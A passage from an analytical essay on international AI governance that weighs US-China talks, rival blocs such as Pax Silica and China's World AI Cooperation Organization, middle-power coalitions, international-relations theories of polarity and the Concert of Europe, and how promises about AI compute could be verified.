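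China could also end the separation whenever it wanted. In July 2024 it suspended talks with Washington on arms control and nuclear proliferation in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It could suspend the AI dialogue over chips in the same way, and would lose little if the dialogue had achieved little by then. The understandings also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge, but Trump has about two years left in office. Keohane's institutions are useful partly because they can outlast the leaders who create them, while an unwritten promise between two presidents may not last beyond their time in office.

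Even a channel that worked perfectly would leave the race for more capable AI unchanged. It could keep an accident from starting a war, but it couldn't reassure a government that feared its rival would soon dominate it. By Powell's reasoning, narrow agreements might be enough if AI shifts the balance of power slowly, but not if the shift is sudden.

### Whether lasting rules need a crisis

Chatham House, a British think tank, argued before the September agreement that substantive and lasting governance of AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than cooperating. The United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home if it chooses. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights. The two countries also disagree about basic facts, and without a shared view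 of the risks they have little to negotiate about.

These obstacles apply mainly to agreements that need enforcement. A government can report an accident without opening its laboratories, and technical talks of the kind Singer proposes could help the two sides agree on the facts. But Chatham House points out that private companies know far more about their models than governments do, and that governments often lack the expertise and legal power to make companies disclose what they know. This affects narrow agreements too, because a government can't use an incident channel to report something a company has kept from it.

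Past agreements give Chatham House some support. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the naval agreement followed years of collisions. Oil-importing countries created the International Energy Agency, one of Keohane's main examples, after the oil shock of 1973. The AI incidents of 2026 likewise preceded the September agreement. But these events all frightened governments while being mild enough for them to recover, and the first serious AI crisis may not be that mild.

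A crisis also leaves governments little time to work out what to do. If an AI agent shut down a Chinese power grid, officials would first want to know whether the United States was responsible, and they might retaliate before they found out. Afterwards, they might accept rules they had refused a month earlier, but someone would need to have written them already. The two governments could use the dialogue now to agree on definitions, test methods for checking each other's claims, and draft stricter limits that neither is yet ready to sign.

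## The view that blocs and middle powers can steady the order

Talks between Washington and Beijing leave out nearly every other government, all of which will have to live with the AI the two countries build. Some analysts think these other governments can help keep the peace by forming blocs, groups of states with similar priorities that set their own rules. The European Union could keep its strict laws, an American-led bloc could give companies more freedom, and a Chinese-led bloc could give the state more control. The blocs would negotiate only about problems that affect more than one bloc, so the world would never have to agree on what AI should value.

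### How blocs could make agreement easier

Suppose four governments rate how strictly the state should control AI models, from 0 (companies decide everything) to 100 (officials approve every model). They prefer 10, 20, 80 and 90. Under a single rule of 50, the governments are on average 35 points from their preferences. If the first two adopt a rule of 15 and the other two a rule of 85, each government is only 5 points from its preference. Measured by the yardstick, a bloc makes the compromise more valuable to its members.

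Blocs also reduce the number of negotiations. Forty states that deal with each other separately form 780 pairs. If they group into four blocs of ten, there are 180 pairs of states within the blocs and six pairs of blocs. But a bloc whose members have argued for months over a common position may find it hard to change that position when it meets the others.

Members of a bloc can share the cost of computing power, and a company that meets the bloc's standards can sell to all of them. States that dislike both American and Chinese terms would have an alternative, which should lead both countries to offer better terms.

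That choice also weakens each bloc's hold on its members, so a small state with alternatives is harder to bully, but its promises are harder to trust. Suppose a state gets a payoff of 6 each period from its bloc, could get 9 once by secretly reselling restricted chips, and would get 2 each period after the bloc expelled it. By the yardstick, it keeps the rules if its discount factor is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. If a rival bloc would take it in and give it 5 each period, the required factor rises to 0.75.

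Even with separate rules, the blocs would still need narrow agreements on dangers that cross borders, such as models that help people make pathogens.

### What members gain and what they give up

The main arrangements differ most in how firmly they hold their members.

| Arrangement | What members gain | What they give up | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica (about 25 signatories) | Investment and better access to American technology | Some freedom to deal with China | No legal duties, but Washington can withhold chips and models |
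| World AI Cooperation Organization (38 signatories) | Training, cheaper technology and a voice in standards | Little so far, except perhaps American trust | A treaty that is mostly about cooperation |
| EU AI Act (27 states) | One set of rules for a large market | Freedom to set separate national rules | Law backed by fines |
| Council of Europe AI convention | A common human rights standard | Some freedom in how public bodies use AI | A treaty for states that ratify it, with no court of its own |
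| Southeast Asian guide and African Union strategy | Shared advice and a common vocabulary | Nothing | Nothing |

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure what AI depends on, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, lists seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. The EU joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

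In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also intend to work together to enforce their rules on sensitive technology and to act against unfair trade practices such as dumping. The text consists of beliefs and intentions, with no deadlines, penalties or required spending.

On 15 November 2026, ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed that they should work together to protect infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and data networks, and technology that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or too much economic power over the signatories. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the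 text, lists five proposed working groups on subjects that include supply chains and security. The declaration creates no binding duties, and two other Pax Silica members, the EU and Kazakhstan, did not sign it.

Officials at the signing discussed what the working groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM. Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but found few tangible results so far beyond a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project in Panama. The Panama project, Pax Pass, would give trusted partners faster customs clearance for AI goods, and its tracking data could also help officials catch smuggled chips.

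Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts the Panama project at $50 million and a proposed Pax Silica fund at $250 million, and notes that it is unclear who will pay and who will monitor the work. Bean puts the Panama project at $50 billion, which is probably a slip, since that would be 200 times the size of the fund.

Access to American technology gives members a stronger reason to stay than anything in the declarations. The United States also offers partners loans and a programme that would build their leading AI companies into American systems, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. A member that accepts these offers will find it expensive to leave.

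### China's organisation and the BRICS proposals

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of China's counterpart, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. No member of the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies signed, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* pointed out.

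The number of signatories has since grown to 38. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post relaying a foreign ministry briefing. A Russian decree approving it took effect on 26 November, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (Клерк.ру, 2026), an article on a Russian business site. According to the article, the agreement itself took effect the same day, but that may be true only for Russia.

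WAICO is meant to help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and training. It has little obvious power to restrain them, and China, its strongest member, has accepted no known limit on its own frontier models. The Business Times argues that even without formal authority, WAICO can shape how countries use AI. For example, a ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models and adopts Chinese technical standards will probably buy Chinese systems later.

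At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iranian officials called for fair and affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Many poorer members presumably want the same. China has already provided it through grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to figures quoted in Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*.

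Xi has had less success with BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. At its summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, he proposed a shared cloud platform and an open-source AI community in which members would develop and use large language models together. The summit's joint declaration mentions neither proposal. The Indian Express's *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem* describes a broader commitment to improve access to AI while keeping it safe and reliable.

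ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) took the omission as a sign that India and the Emirates have doubts. They may, but the group released its declaration the day before Xi's speech, which could partly explain the omission. China will chair BRICS in 2027 and can raise the plan again then.

India has its own reasons for caution. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) reports that India funds its own models, joined Pax Silica in February 2026, and used its AI summit in Delhi that month to propose a path between Washington and Beijing.

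### Europe's laws and the looser regional texts

The EU is the only one of these groups that can punish a company for breaking its AI rules. The AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand evaluations of general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, according to ETV Bharat. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some duties, unless their model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

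Companies often prefer to build one product for every market, so European rules can spread without a treaty. But competition also affects the rules. In 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, written when the delay was still a proposal, described it as part of a wider shift towards the American approach.

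The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention binds only those that ratify it. They must make sure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have more choice over how to deal with private companies. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, so a government could comply fully while racing to build AI weapons.

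The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide in 2024 for organisations that use AI for commercial, non-military purposes. African Union governments endorsed a continental strategy the same year. Neither creates enforceable duties, but both can be useful. Officials in a country without AI specialists can copy good wording from them into national law, and governments that use the same terms can more easily take a common position at the United Nations.

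These texts give their members little influence over the companies and governments that build frontier models. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines said in November that ASEAN members should help decide where AI goes and "should not be only customers". Yet he called Pax Silica his country's best chance to join that discussion, according to Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026). Student groups were protesting a planned Pax Silica technology hub, partly because they feared it would draw the Philippines into the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

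### Could middle powers become a third force?

Belonging to an American bloc does not guarantee a country access to American AI. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company disabled its two most capable models worldwide, according to the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026). Leicht argued in *The Moonshot* (2026) that Washington acted for reasons of domestic cybersecurity and had not seriously considered the effect on its allies. China has similar legal power over its own laboratories.

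The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that middle powers reduce this risk by pooling their resources. The EU would start a group with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. They would share the cost of frontier development and bet on methods that the leaders have neglected, for example in robotics. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* recommends smaller groups, such as one combining India's engineers, France's low-carbon computing and Japan's precision hardware. It cites two models: Airbus, in which European companies joined to compete with American aircraft makers, and CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund jointly.

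The United States and China host around 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. They released 73 leading models in 2024, compared with 13 from everyone else. In Segal's figures for 2025, other countries also have about 10 percent of the world's GPU performance, two-thirds of China's share. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier, so the other countries could be serious competitors if they all pooled everything they had. But no club will come close to pooling that much, because private companies own much of the capacity and already use it to serve customers.

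The gap in money is wider. Europe's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has 38 participating countries and a budget of at least €8.2 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Sovereign AI Will Run Faster on Shared Compute*. That is about €1.2 billion a year, and private AI investment in the United States is roughly 200 times that. Gulf governments have more to spend. Their investment funds put over $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council.

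Airbus is an encouraging precedent, but it took about three decades to catch up with Boeing. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, whereas an airliner design sells for decades. CERN has an easier task because it does not have to beat a commercial rival.

Leicht notes that middle powers have tried for years to approach the AI frontier and failed. He would rather see them negotiate reliable access to American AI and make the United States depend on them in return. But if frontier AI proves decisive and the US government remains unpredictable, he thinks a country that wants real independence will need its own frontier system, whatever it costs.

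Middle powers might also pressure the leaders without matching their AI. *Digital swing states* suggests that a group of them could threaten to switch to open-weight models if Washington restricted access. The threat is fairly credible, because the best of these models are only months behind closed ones and nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. But many of the strongest are Chinese, and a country still needs chips to run them.

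Some middle powers control parts of the AI chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory those chips use. If the Dutch and South Korean governments acted together, they could slow both leading powers. But this would be very risky for them, because ASML's machines contain American parts and both countries rely on American military protection.

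Joint diplomacy takes fewer resources. In the autumn of 2026, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. The signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The statement only called for action, but Britain could take up the subject when it leads the G20 in 2027.

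In Armstrong's model, an extra competitor usually makes a race more dangerous. A third bloc could have this effect if it built its own superintelligence, but not if it used its chips, money and votes to demand restraint from the leaders.

### The United Arab Emirates in several groups at once

The Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). They have since signed the San Francisco Declaration and the Norwegian and Finnish statement, and they belong to BRICS. They can ask for American chips, keep talking to Beijing and Moscow, and join other middle powers in calling for limits on the companies whose technology they buy.

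The benefits are considerable. The Emirates have an AI partnership with Washington, and Microsoft plans to invest more than $10 billion in the Emirates and three other Gulf states by 2030. The Emirati government is also planning a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

But the American chips come with conditions. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the Commerce Department published its rule on data centres in third countries on the day the Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. Washington has a say in who an Emirati data centre's customers are, even if an Emirati company owns the building and pays for the electricity.

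Shared membership did not protect the Emirates either. Iran is also in BRICS, yet *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain during Iran's 2026 war with the United States. Because Amazon is American, the partnership with Washington may have helped make the data centres targets. Amazon has decided not to restore one of its three Emirati zones. The Emirati government may now spread its planned campus over several sites and put some of them underground, according to a Reuters report cited by Entrepreneur Middle East.

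The Emirates gained money, technology and contacts from overlapping groups, but not control over their chips or safety from attack. They have strong reasons to want calm between Washington and Beijing, because they would lose a great deal if they had to choose between them.

### Do blocs calm rivalry or harden it?

Critics see Pax Silica as a tool for shutting China out. The declarations do not name China, and the State Department said at the launch that it did not mean to isolate any country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). But Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, said in a talk at the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing exclusive groupings.

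Both governments have some reason for suspicion. Americans can point to Chinese restrictions on critical minerals and argue that they need suppliers who will not use trade as a weapon. Chinese officials can see the coalition as formed to enforce the chip controls. The result is again a security dilemma, in which each new member of one bloc gives the other a reason to recruit.

China presents WAICO as open to everyone, and its ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The offer carries little risk for China, because the United States is unlikely to join an organisation based in Shanghai. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Business Standard that the two governments speak differently largely because Washington already has a powerful network of allies, while Beijing still has to win over other countries.

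Exclusion can also push states towards the other side. Some observers quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described Pax Silica as a club whose members could control access to semiconductors. Bean mentions criticism that Pax Silica leaves out Canada and Mexico, and he warns that countries may choose less secure AI if they see no clear benefit in the American offer.

Dependence on the United States and China is harder to fix. Gupta describes a trap in which a country that relies on one great power inherits that power's priorities, while one that buys from several suppliers finds that nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Even a country that builds AI at home needs foreign chips. If a bloc's members can't refuse their leader anything important, the bloc only extends that leader's power, and the world still has only two parties that matter.

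Defenders of blocs reply that overlapping membership keeps the sides from separating completely. A state with ties to both sides loses heavily if the two break off relations, so it has reason to carry messages between them and argue against extreme measures. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. It has an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and it received a record $2.8 billion of direct investment from China in 2025. Indonesia, also a founding member of WAICO, wants to work with both sides, and the second phase of the Panama project would include it.

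This reply is strongest while the two leaders compete for members. The State Department has since warned that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. The word "substantively" leaves room for a state that attends WAICO meetings and does little else. Singapore, which helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, says it is considering joining WAICO. If it joins and keeps its place in the American working groups, dual membership will have passed its first serious test. If Washington makes it choose, other states will know that they can belong to both blocs only while the leaders allow it.

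## Whether more great powers make an order more or less stable

If a group of middle powers built its own frontier AI, the number of leading AI powers would rise from two to three. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about whether a change like that makes war more or less likely, though they were thinking of armies and nuclear weapons. Some define stability as the great powers avoiding war with each other, and others define it as every state surviving. Krzyżanowska-Skowronek (2020) reviews this research and attributes many of its contradictory conclusions to differing assumptions and oversimplified models.

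### The case for many powers

Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), argued that war should become rarer as a system moves from two great powers to many. A system of n powers has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. When there is only one pair, every dispute sets the same two governments against each other. In a system with more pairs, a government's opponent on trade may be its ally in a border dispute, which gives it a reason not to make that opponent a permanent enemy.

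With more great powers, each government also has to divide its attention among more rivals. A power that watches all its rivals equally gives each one half of its attention when there are three powers and a quarter when there are five. Deutsch and Singer thought that two states are unlikely to fight unless they give each other a minimum amount of attention. They also expected arms races to be slower with more powers, because a government would see only part of a rival's new weapons as a threat to itself.

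Adding great powers does less to slow arms races than it seems to, because it slows the race between any two powers but not the total build-up. Suppose that each power builds 11 missiles for every 10 that it thinks threaten it. With two powers, if one builds 10 missiles, the other builds 11, and the first then builds about 12 more. With three powers, if one builds 10, the other two each see only five of them as a threat and build 5.5. That still makes 11 in total, and the next round again brings about 12.

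Deutsch and Singer accepted that a system of many powers may not last. If great powers occasionally collapse and no new ones replace them, the number eventually falls to two or one.

### The case for two

Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) and *Theory of International Politics* (1979), that an order with two great powers is more stable than one with several. His example was the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each knew who its main rival was and responded quickly to anything it did, so neither could build up an advantage unnoticed. Neither needed its allies to survive, so each could restrain them, as the United States did in 1956 when it made Britain and France withdraw from the Suez Canal. In 1914, by contrast, Germany needed Austria-Hungary, its only dependable ally, and followed it into a general war.

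Waltz (2000) added that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of states grows, and that coalitions are hard to assess. A government in a five-power world that plans to fight one rival has to guess what the other three will do. If each could help it, help its rival or stay out, there are 27 possible combinations. Waltz saw divided attention as a source of fatal mistakes, whereas Deutsch and Singer thought it would calm governments.

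He conceded that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but thought this would lead only to extra spending and some limited wars. That is less reassuring for AI, where one power could start a major war by sabotaging a harmless data centre.

John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), agreed that an order with two great powers is safest. One of his reasons was buck-passing, a form of the volunteer's dilemma. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that another would contain Germany. Mearsheimer thought multipolarity was most dangerous when one power was strong enough to try to dominate the rest, as Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany were. He thought it was less dangerous when the powers were roughly balanced, but still more dangerous than bipolarity.

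Dale Copeland disagreed in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argued that a declining power in a bipolar world has only one rival to defeat, so it may attack even if the two are about equally strong. With several powers, it would attack only if it were much stronger than each of the others, because they could overwhelm it after an exhausting war. Copeland's argument fits Powell's theory that bargains fail when power shifts fast, and AI could shift power faster than industry ever did.

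### The case for one

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that American dominance after the Cold War was both peaceful and durable. The United States' lead in military, economic and technological power was too large for any state to hope to challenge, so there was no contest for first place. The other major powers were also close neighbours with more to fear from one another than from a country across an ocean, so they were unlikely to ally against the United States.

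Waltz considered unipolarity the least durable arrangement, because weaker states will try to balance against even a well-meaning dominant power. Nuno Monteiro pointed out that unipolarity hadn't been very peaceful, since the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. Those wars were against much weaker opponents, so Wohlforth may still be right that a single dominant power prevents wars between great powers.

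However, American dominance after the Cold War is poor evidence about exclusive alignment, because Russia and China kept their nuclear weapons and the United States could never dictate terms to them. A country whose AI could disarm its rivals would have a kind of power that Wohlforth did not study.

### When every state can survive

Ordeshook, Niou and Rose analyzed the problem mathematically in *The Balance of Power* (1989). They call a system stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resource stability is a stricter condition, under which wealth and power shift between states only because some economies grow faster than others.

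Suppose that states A, B and C hold 45, 30 and 25 of the world's 100 units of resources, that the side with more resources wins any war, and that equal sides fight to a draw. Nobody holds more than half, so any two states can defeat the third. If B helped A conquer C and A took more than five of C's units, A would hold over half of the total and could then conquer B as well. B therefore has a selfish reason to help C survive.

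C can also protect itself by giving A five units, which leaves 50, 30 and 20. A still can't defeat the other two together, and B will now oppose any further gain by A. B can't safely attack C either, because A could join in against B and end up with more than half. C has lost a fifth of its units, but it survives, and nobody can profitably attack anyone. Niou and Ordeshook (1990) build on this idea in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* and find that a balance of power can protect every state without an outside enforcer. They compare their model to the frictionless planes of introductory physics, so they don't claim that the real world works this way.

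In this model, a state's usefulness to others protects it. If a fourth state is added and the four hold 40, 30, 25 and 5, the smallest can't turn any losing side into a winning one, so nobody needs it. If they instead hold 40, 25, 20 and 15, every state can decide the outcome of some war. A small country with little AI of its own would be safer if it controlled something that a larger power needed to win, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

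Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, found that systems of two to five states can be stable, and that three is in one sense the most stable number. He also found that states may become less secure when they can make binding agreements. In his example, A and B could conquer C together, but B refuses because it can't trust A to stop at a fair share. If an enforcer could guarantee each of them exactly half of C, they could safely divide it. This result complicates proposals to have AI enforce treaties. A perfectly reliable bargain between the United States and China would solve their commitment problem, but it would also remove the distrust that now makes it harder for them to combine against other states.

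All these models assume that states can add their resources together and that the larger side wins. Nuclear weapons weaken both assumptions, because a state with a small arsenal that can survive an attack may deter a much larger one.

### Whether a rival's gains still matter

Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but a much smaller one among many.

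Suppose a deal gives power A a gain of 3 and power B a gain of 4, and A cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of its rivals. If B is the only rival, A would fall behind by 1, so it refuses. If there are five powers and the other three gain nothing, A's four rivals gain an average of 1. A would move ahead by 2, so it accepts.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objected that governments compare their gains as percentages, and that the number of states now rises mainly because existing ones break up. He found that, under these assumptions, relative gains can still discourage cooperation as the number grows. A government may also care about some rivals more than others. If American officials compare themselves only with China, the presence of more states won't make them more willing to cooperate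 with it. Snidal himself accepted that relative gains may still influence who cooperates with whom when a few states matter much more than the rest.

### The Concert of Europe

The Concert of Europe is the best historical example of great powers with different political ideals accepting less than they wanted. After defeating Napoleon, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed in 1815 to keep meeting to preserve the peace, and in 1818 they admitted France. Britain had a powerful parliament, while the Russian tsar ruled without one.

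The Concert had few written rules. By custom, the powers discussed serious disputes together, didn't change borders in Europe without each other's consent, and avoided humiliating one another. They were still prepared to fight one another, though. At the Congress of Vienna, where they redrew the map of Europe, Russia wanted nearly all of Poland and Prussia wanted all of Saxony. Austria, Britain and France secretly agreed in January 1815 to fight if necessary, and Russia and Prussia settled for less.

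Their ideological differences soon caused trouble. At the Congress of Troppau in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to intervene against revolutions in other countries. Britain rejected this as a general principle but didn't stop Austria from crushing a revolt in Naples the following year. In 1823 France invaded Spain to restore the king's full powers, despite British objections. The great congresses then ended, though the powers kept meeting in smaller conferences.

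One of these dealt with Belgium, which rebelled against its Dutch king in 1830. The three eastern monarchies would have preferred the Dutch king to win. Some French politicians wanted to annex the country, and the Belgians offered their throne to a son of the French king. Britain wanted to keep France out. Every great power compromised by agreeing to an independent, neutral Belgium, and the French king declined the throne on his son's behalf.

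The five powers did not fight each other until 1854, when Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea. The Concert does not fully explain these 39 years of peace, because the powers were also exhausted and afraid of revolution. Branislav Slantchev argued in *Territory and Commitment* (2005) that the peace was self-enforcing because the borders drawn at Vienna gave each power enough worth defending.

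Robert Jervis explained in *From Balance to Concert* (1985) why concerts of great powers are rare. They follow a long war against a state that tried to dominate the others, because such a war makes the winners dread another one and teaches them to work together. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation becomes more rewarding, cheating less tempting, and each side more confident that the others will cooperate. Jervis found only two examples since the Concert of Europe, one after each world war, and each lasted about a year. The United States and China have no recent victory of this kind, so they would need another source of shared fear. The most likely one is a serious loss of control over AI.

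The Concert weakened as the generation that had fought Napoleon left office. The revolutions of 1848 drove out Metternich, the Austrian statesman who had done much to hold it together, and a new French ruler, Napoleon III, wanted to overturn the settlement of 1815. The decline of the Ottoman Empire also offered the powers gains they had no agreed way to share. In 1853 Austria, Britain, France and Prussia drafted a compromise to settle a Russian dispute with the Ottomans. Russia accepted it, but the Ottoman government, which had not helped draft it, demanded changes, and the plan collapsed. A deal between Washington and Beijing could fail in the same way if it depended on countries that had no say in it. The Concert also kept the peace partly by sacrificing the interests of people it excluded, such as the rebels in Naples.

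Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan proposed a modern version in *The New Concert of Powers* (2021). China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States would form a standing forum with permanent representatives and regular summits. They would work by consensus, set aside their differences over how countries govern themselves, and make no binding decisions. Less than a year later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which showed how far it was from accepting the forum's main rule of respecting existing borders. The invasion doesn't prove that a concert would have failed, since none existed.

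A forum of this kind for AI would bring both leaders together with several of the states that depend on them. Like the original Concert, it would have no inspectors, so its diplomats could not see a secret training run the way diplomats could see armies cross a border in 1831.

### What the record of wars shows

Political scientists have tested these theories with the Correlates of War data, which cover wars, alliances and national strength since 1816. In 1972 J. David Singer and two colleagues found that when a few states held most of the power, wars between major powers were larger in the nineteenth century but smaller in the twentieth, which counts against a general law about polarity.

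Frank Wayman offered a partial explanation in *Bipolarity and War* (1984). "Bipolar" can mean either that two states are far stronger than the rest or that most states have joined one of two hostile camps. Europe has had periods when both were true, when only one was, and when neither was.

| | States spread across many alignments | States in two hostile camps |
|---|---|---|
| **Power shared among several states** | Between the First World War and the rise of Hitler | Second World War |
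| **Two dominant powers** | Early 1970s, to some extent | Early 1950s |

Using data for 1815 to 1965, Wayman found that wars in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries tended to be smaller when two states dominated. When states divided into two camps, war was more likely in the twentieth century, but apparently not in the nineteenth. Waltz could therefore be partly right, as could Deutsch and Singer, since two dominant powers may keep wars small while varied alignments make them less frequent.

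The variety helps because states friendly with both sides can host talks, suggest terms that neither side could propose, or judge a dispute. In 1968, for example, the United States and North Vietnam agreed to hold talks in Paris. But Wayman warned that governments can exploit overlapping ties. The Soviet Union gained influence among Arab states that disliked communism by arming them against Israel, which worsened that conflict.

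These findings are weak evidence. The two world wars account for most of the deaths, so the results depend heavily on them. The only modern period with two dominant powers was also the first with nuclear weapons, and Wayman's data cover just its first 20 years. States also join alliances because they expect a war, so the danger may have created the two camps rather than the reverse. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita concluded that polarity has only a weak statistical relationship with conflict, and that much depends on how governments deal with uncertainty and risk.

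### Is AI bipolar?

The United States and China lead in frontier models, with American companies a few months ahead. The United States is nearly the only great power in computing capacity. Anyone who tried to dominate by force would also have to contend with Russia's nuclear weapons.

Under Wayman's definition, power is bipolar only if the two strongest states can defend themselves without help. The United States and the Soviet Union could do so in the 1960s. Today, American AI companies rely on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make their chips, and China can't freely buy the most advanced ones. The present order is therefore less bipolar than the Cold War order, and a crisis over Taiwan could draw in both countries much as Serbia drew in the powers of 1914.

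Waltz's theory is somewhat reassuring, because two governments that concentrate on each other should be less likely to miss an important change. But that assumes each can see what the other is doing. Copeland's warning also seems more relevant than it did in the Cold War, since either government could conclude within months that it was falling behind for good.

Several middle powers still belong to both US-led and Chinese-led groups, so alignments on AI resemble those of the early 1970s more than those of the early 1950s. On Wayman's evidence, this is the most stable arrangement. If Washington or Beijing forced its partners to choose, it might gain more reliable followers, but it would lose the states best placed to mediate. The evidence for this is thin, but the policy it supports, tolerating dual membership, requires both powers to give up fairly little.

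More signatories also give an agreement more ways to fail. If each power independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping its promise, two would both keep it 90 percent of the time, and five would all keep it 77 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to begin limits on the most dangerous systems with the few states that could build them. Other countries would still need real influence over the agreement, because they could obstruct it and because, as Wagner's result suggests, they have reason to fear what two leading powers might do with a promise they could enforce.

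### Evidence that would separate the theories

The arrival of a third frontier power would be the most informative test. American and Chinese officials would react less sharply to each other's advances if Deutsch and Singer are right. If Waltz is right, they would misjudge each other more often, and each side might leave the other to restrain the newcomer. Investigators could track misjudgments by counting false alarms and measuring how long governments took to correct them.

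A growing American lead in AI would test Wohlforth's theory. He would expect other countries to stop competing and seek good terms, whereas Waltz would expect them to pool their computer chips and money against the leader. Even if many countries rushed to join American-led groups, that wouldn't show who was right, because they might join to get technology while secretly preparing to do without it.

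Researchers could also compare technologies within the same period. Two countries may dominate one technology and five may dominate another, while the governments and their nuclear weapons stay the same. If rivals reached and kept agreements more often on technologies with more leading countries, that would support Snidal's argument about relative gains, provided the stakes were similar. This comparison would avoid the greatest weakness of the historical studies, which can't separate the effect of having two superpowers from the effect of nuclear weapons.

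## Whether promises about AI can be checked and enforced

A government that can't tell whether its rival is keeping a promise has little reason to keep its own. Pauses, shared laboratories and guaranteed shares of the outcome all depend on governments being able to detect cheating early enough to respond, and to respond strongly enough to deter it.

### Four things governments could promise

Governments could promise to limit the computing power they use to train AI, avoid certain uses of AI, test models for safety, or build agreed values into them.

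Limits on computing power are the easiest to check because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips running for months. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that outsiders can detect such a project, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and engineers can count the operations that chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a halt led by the United States and China, relies on such limits.

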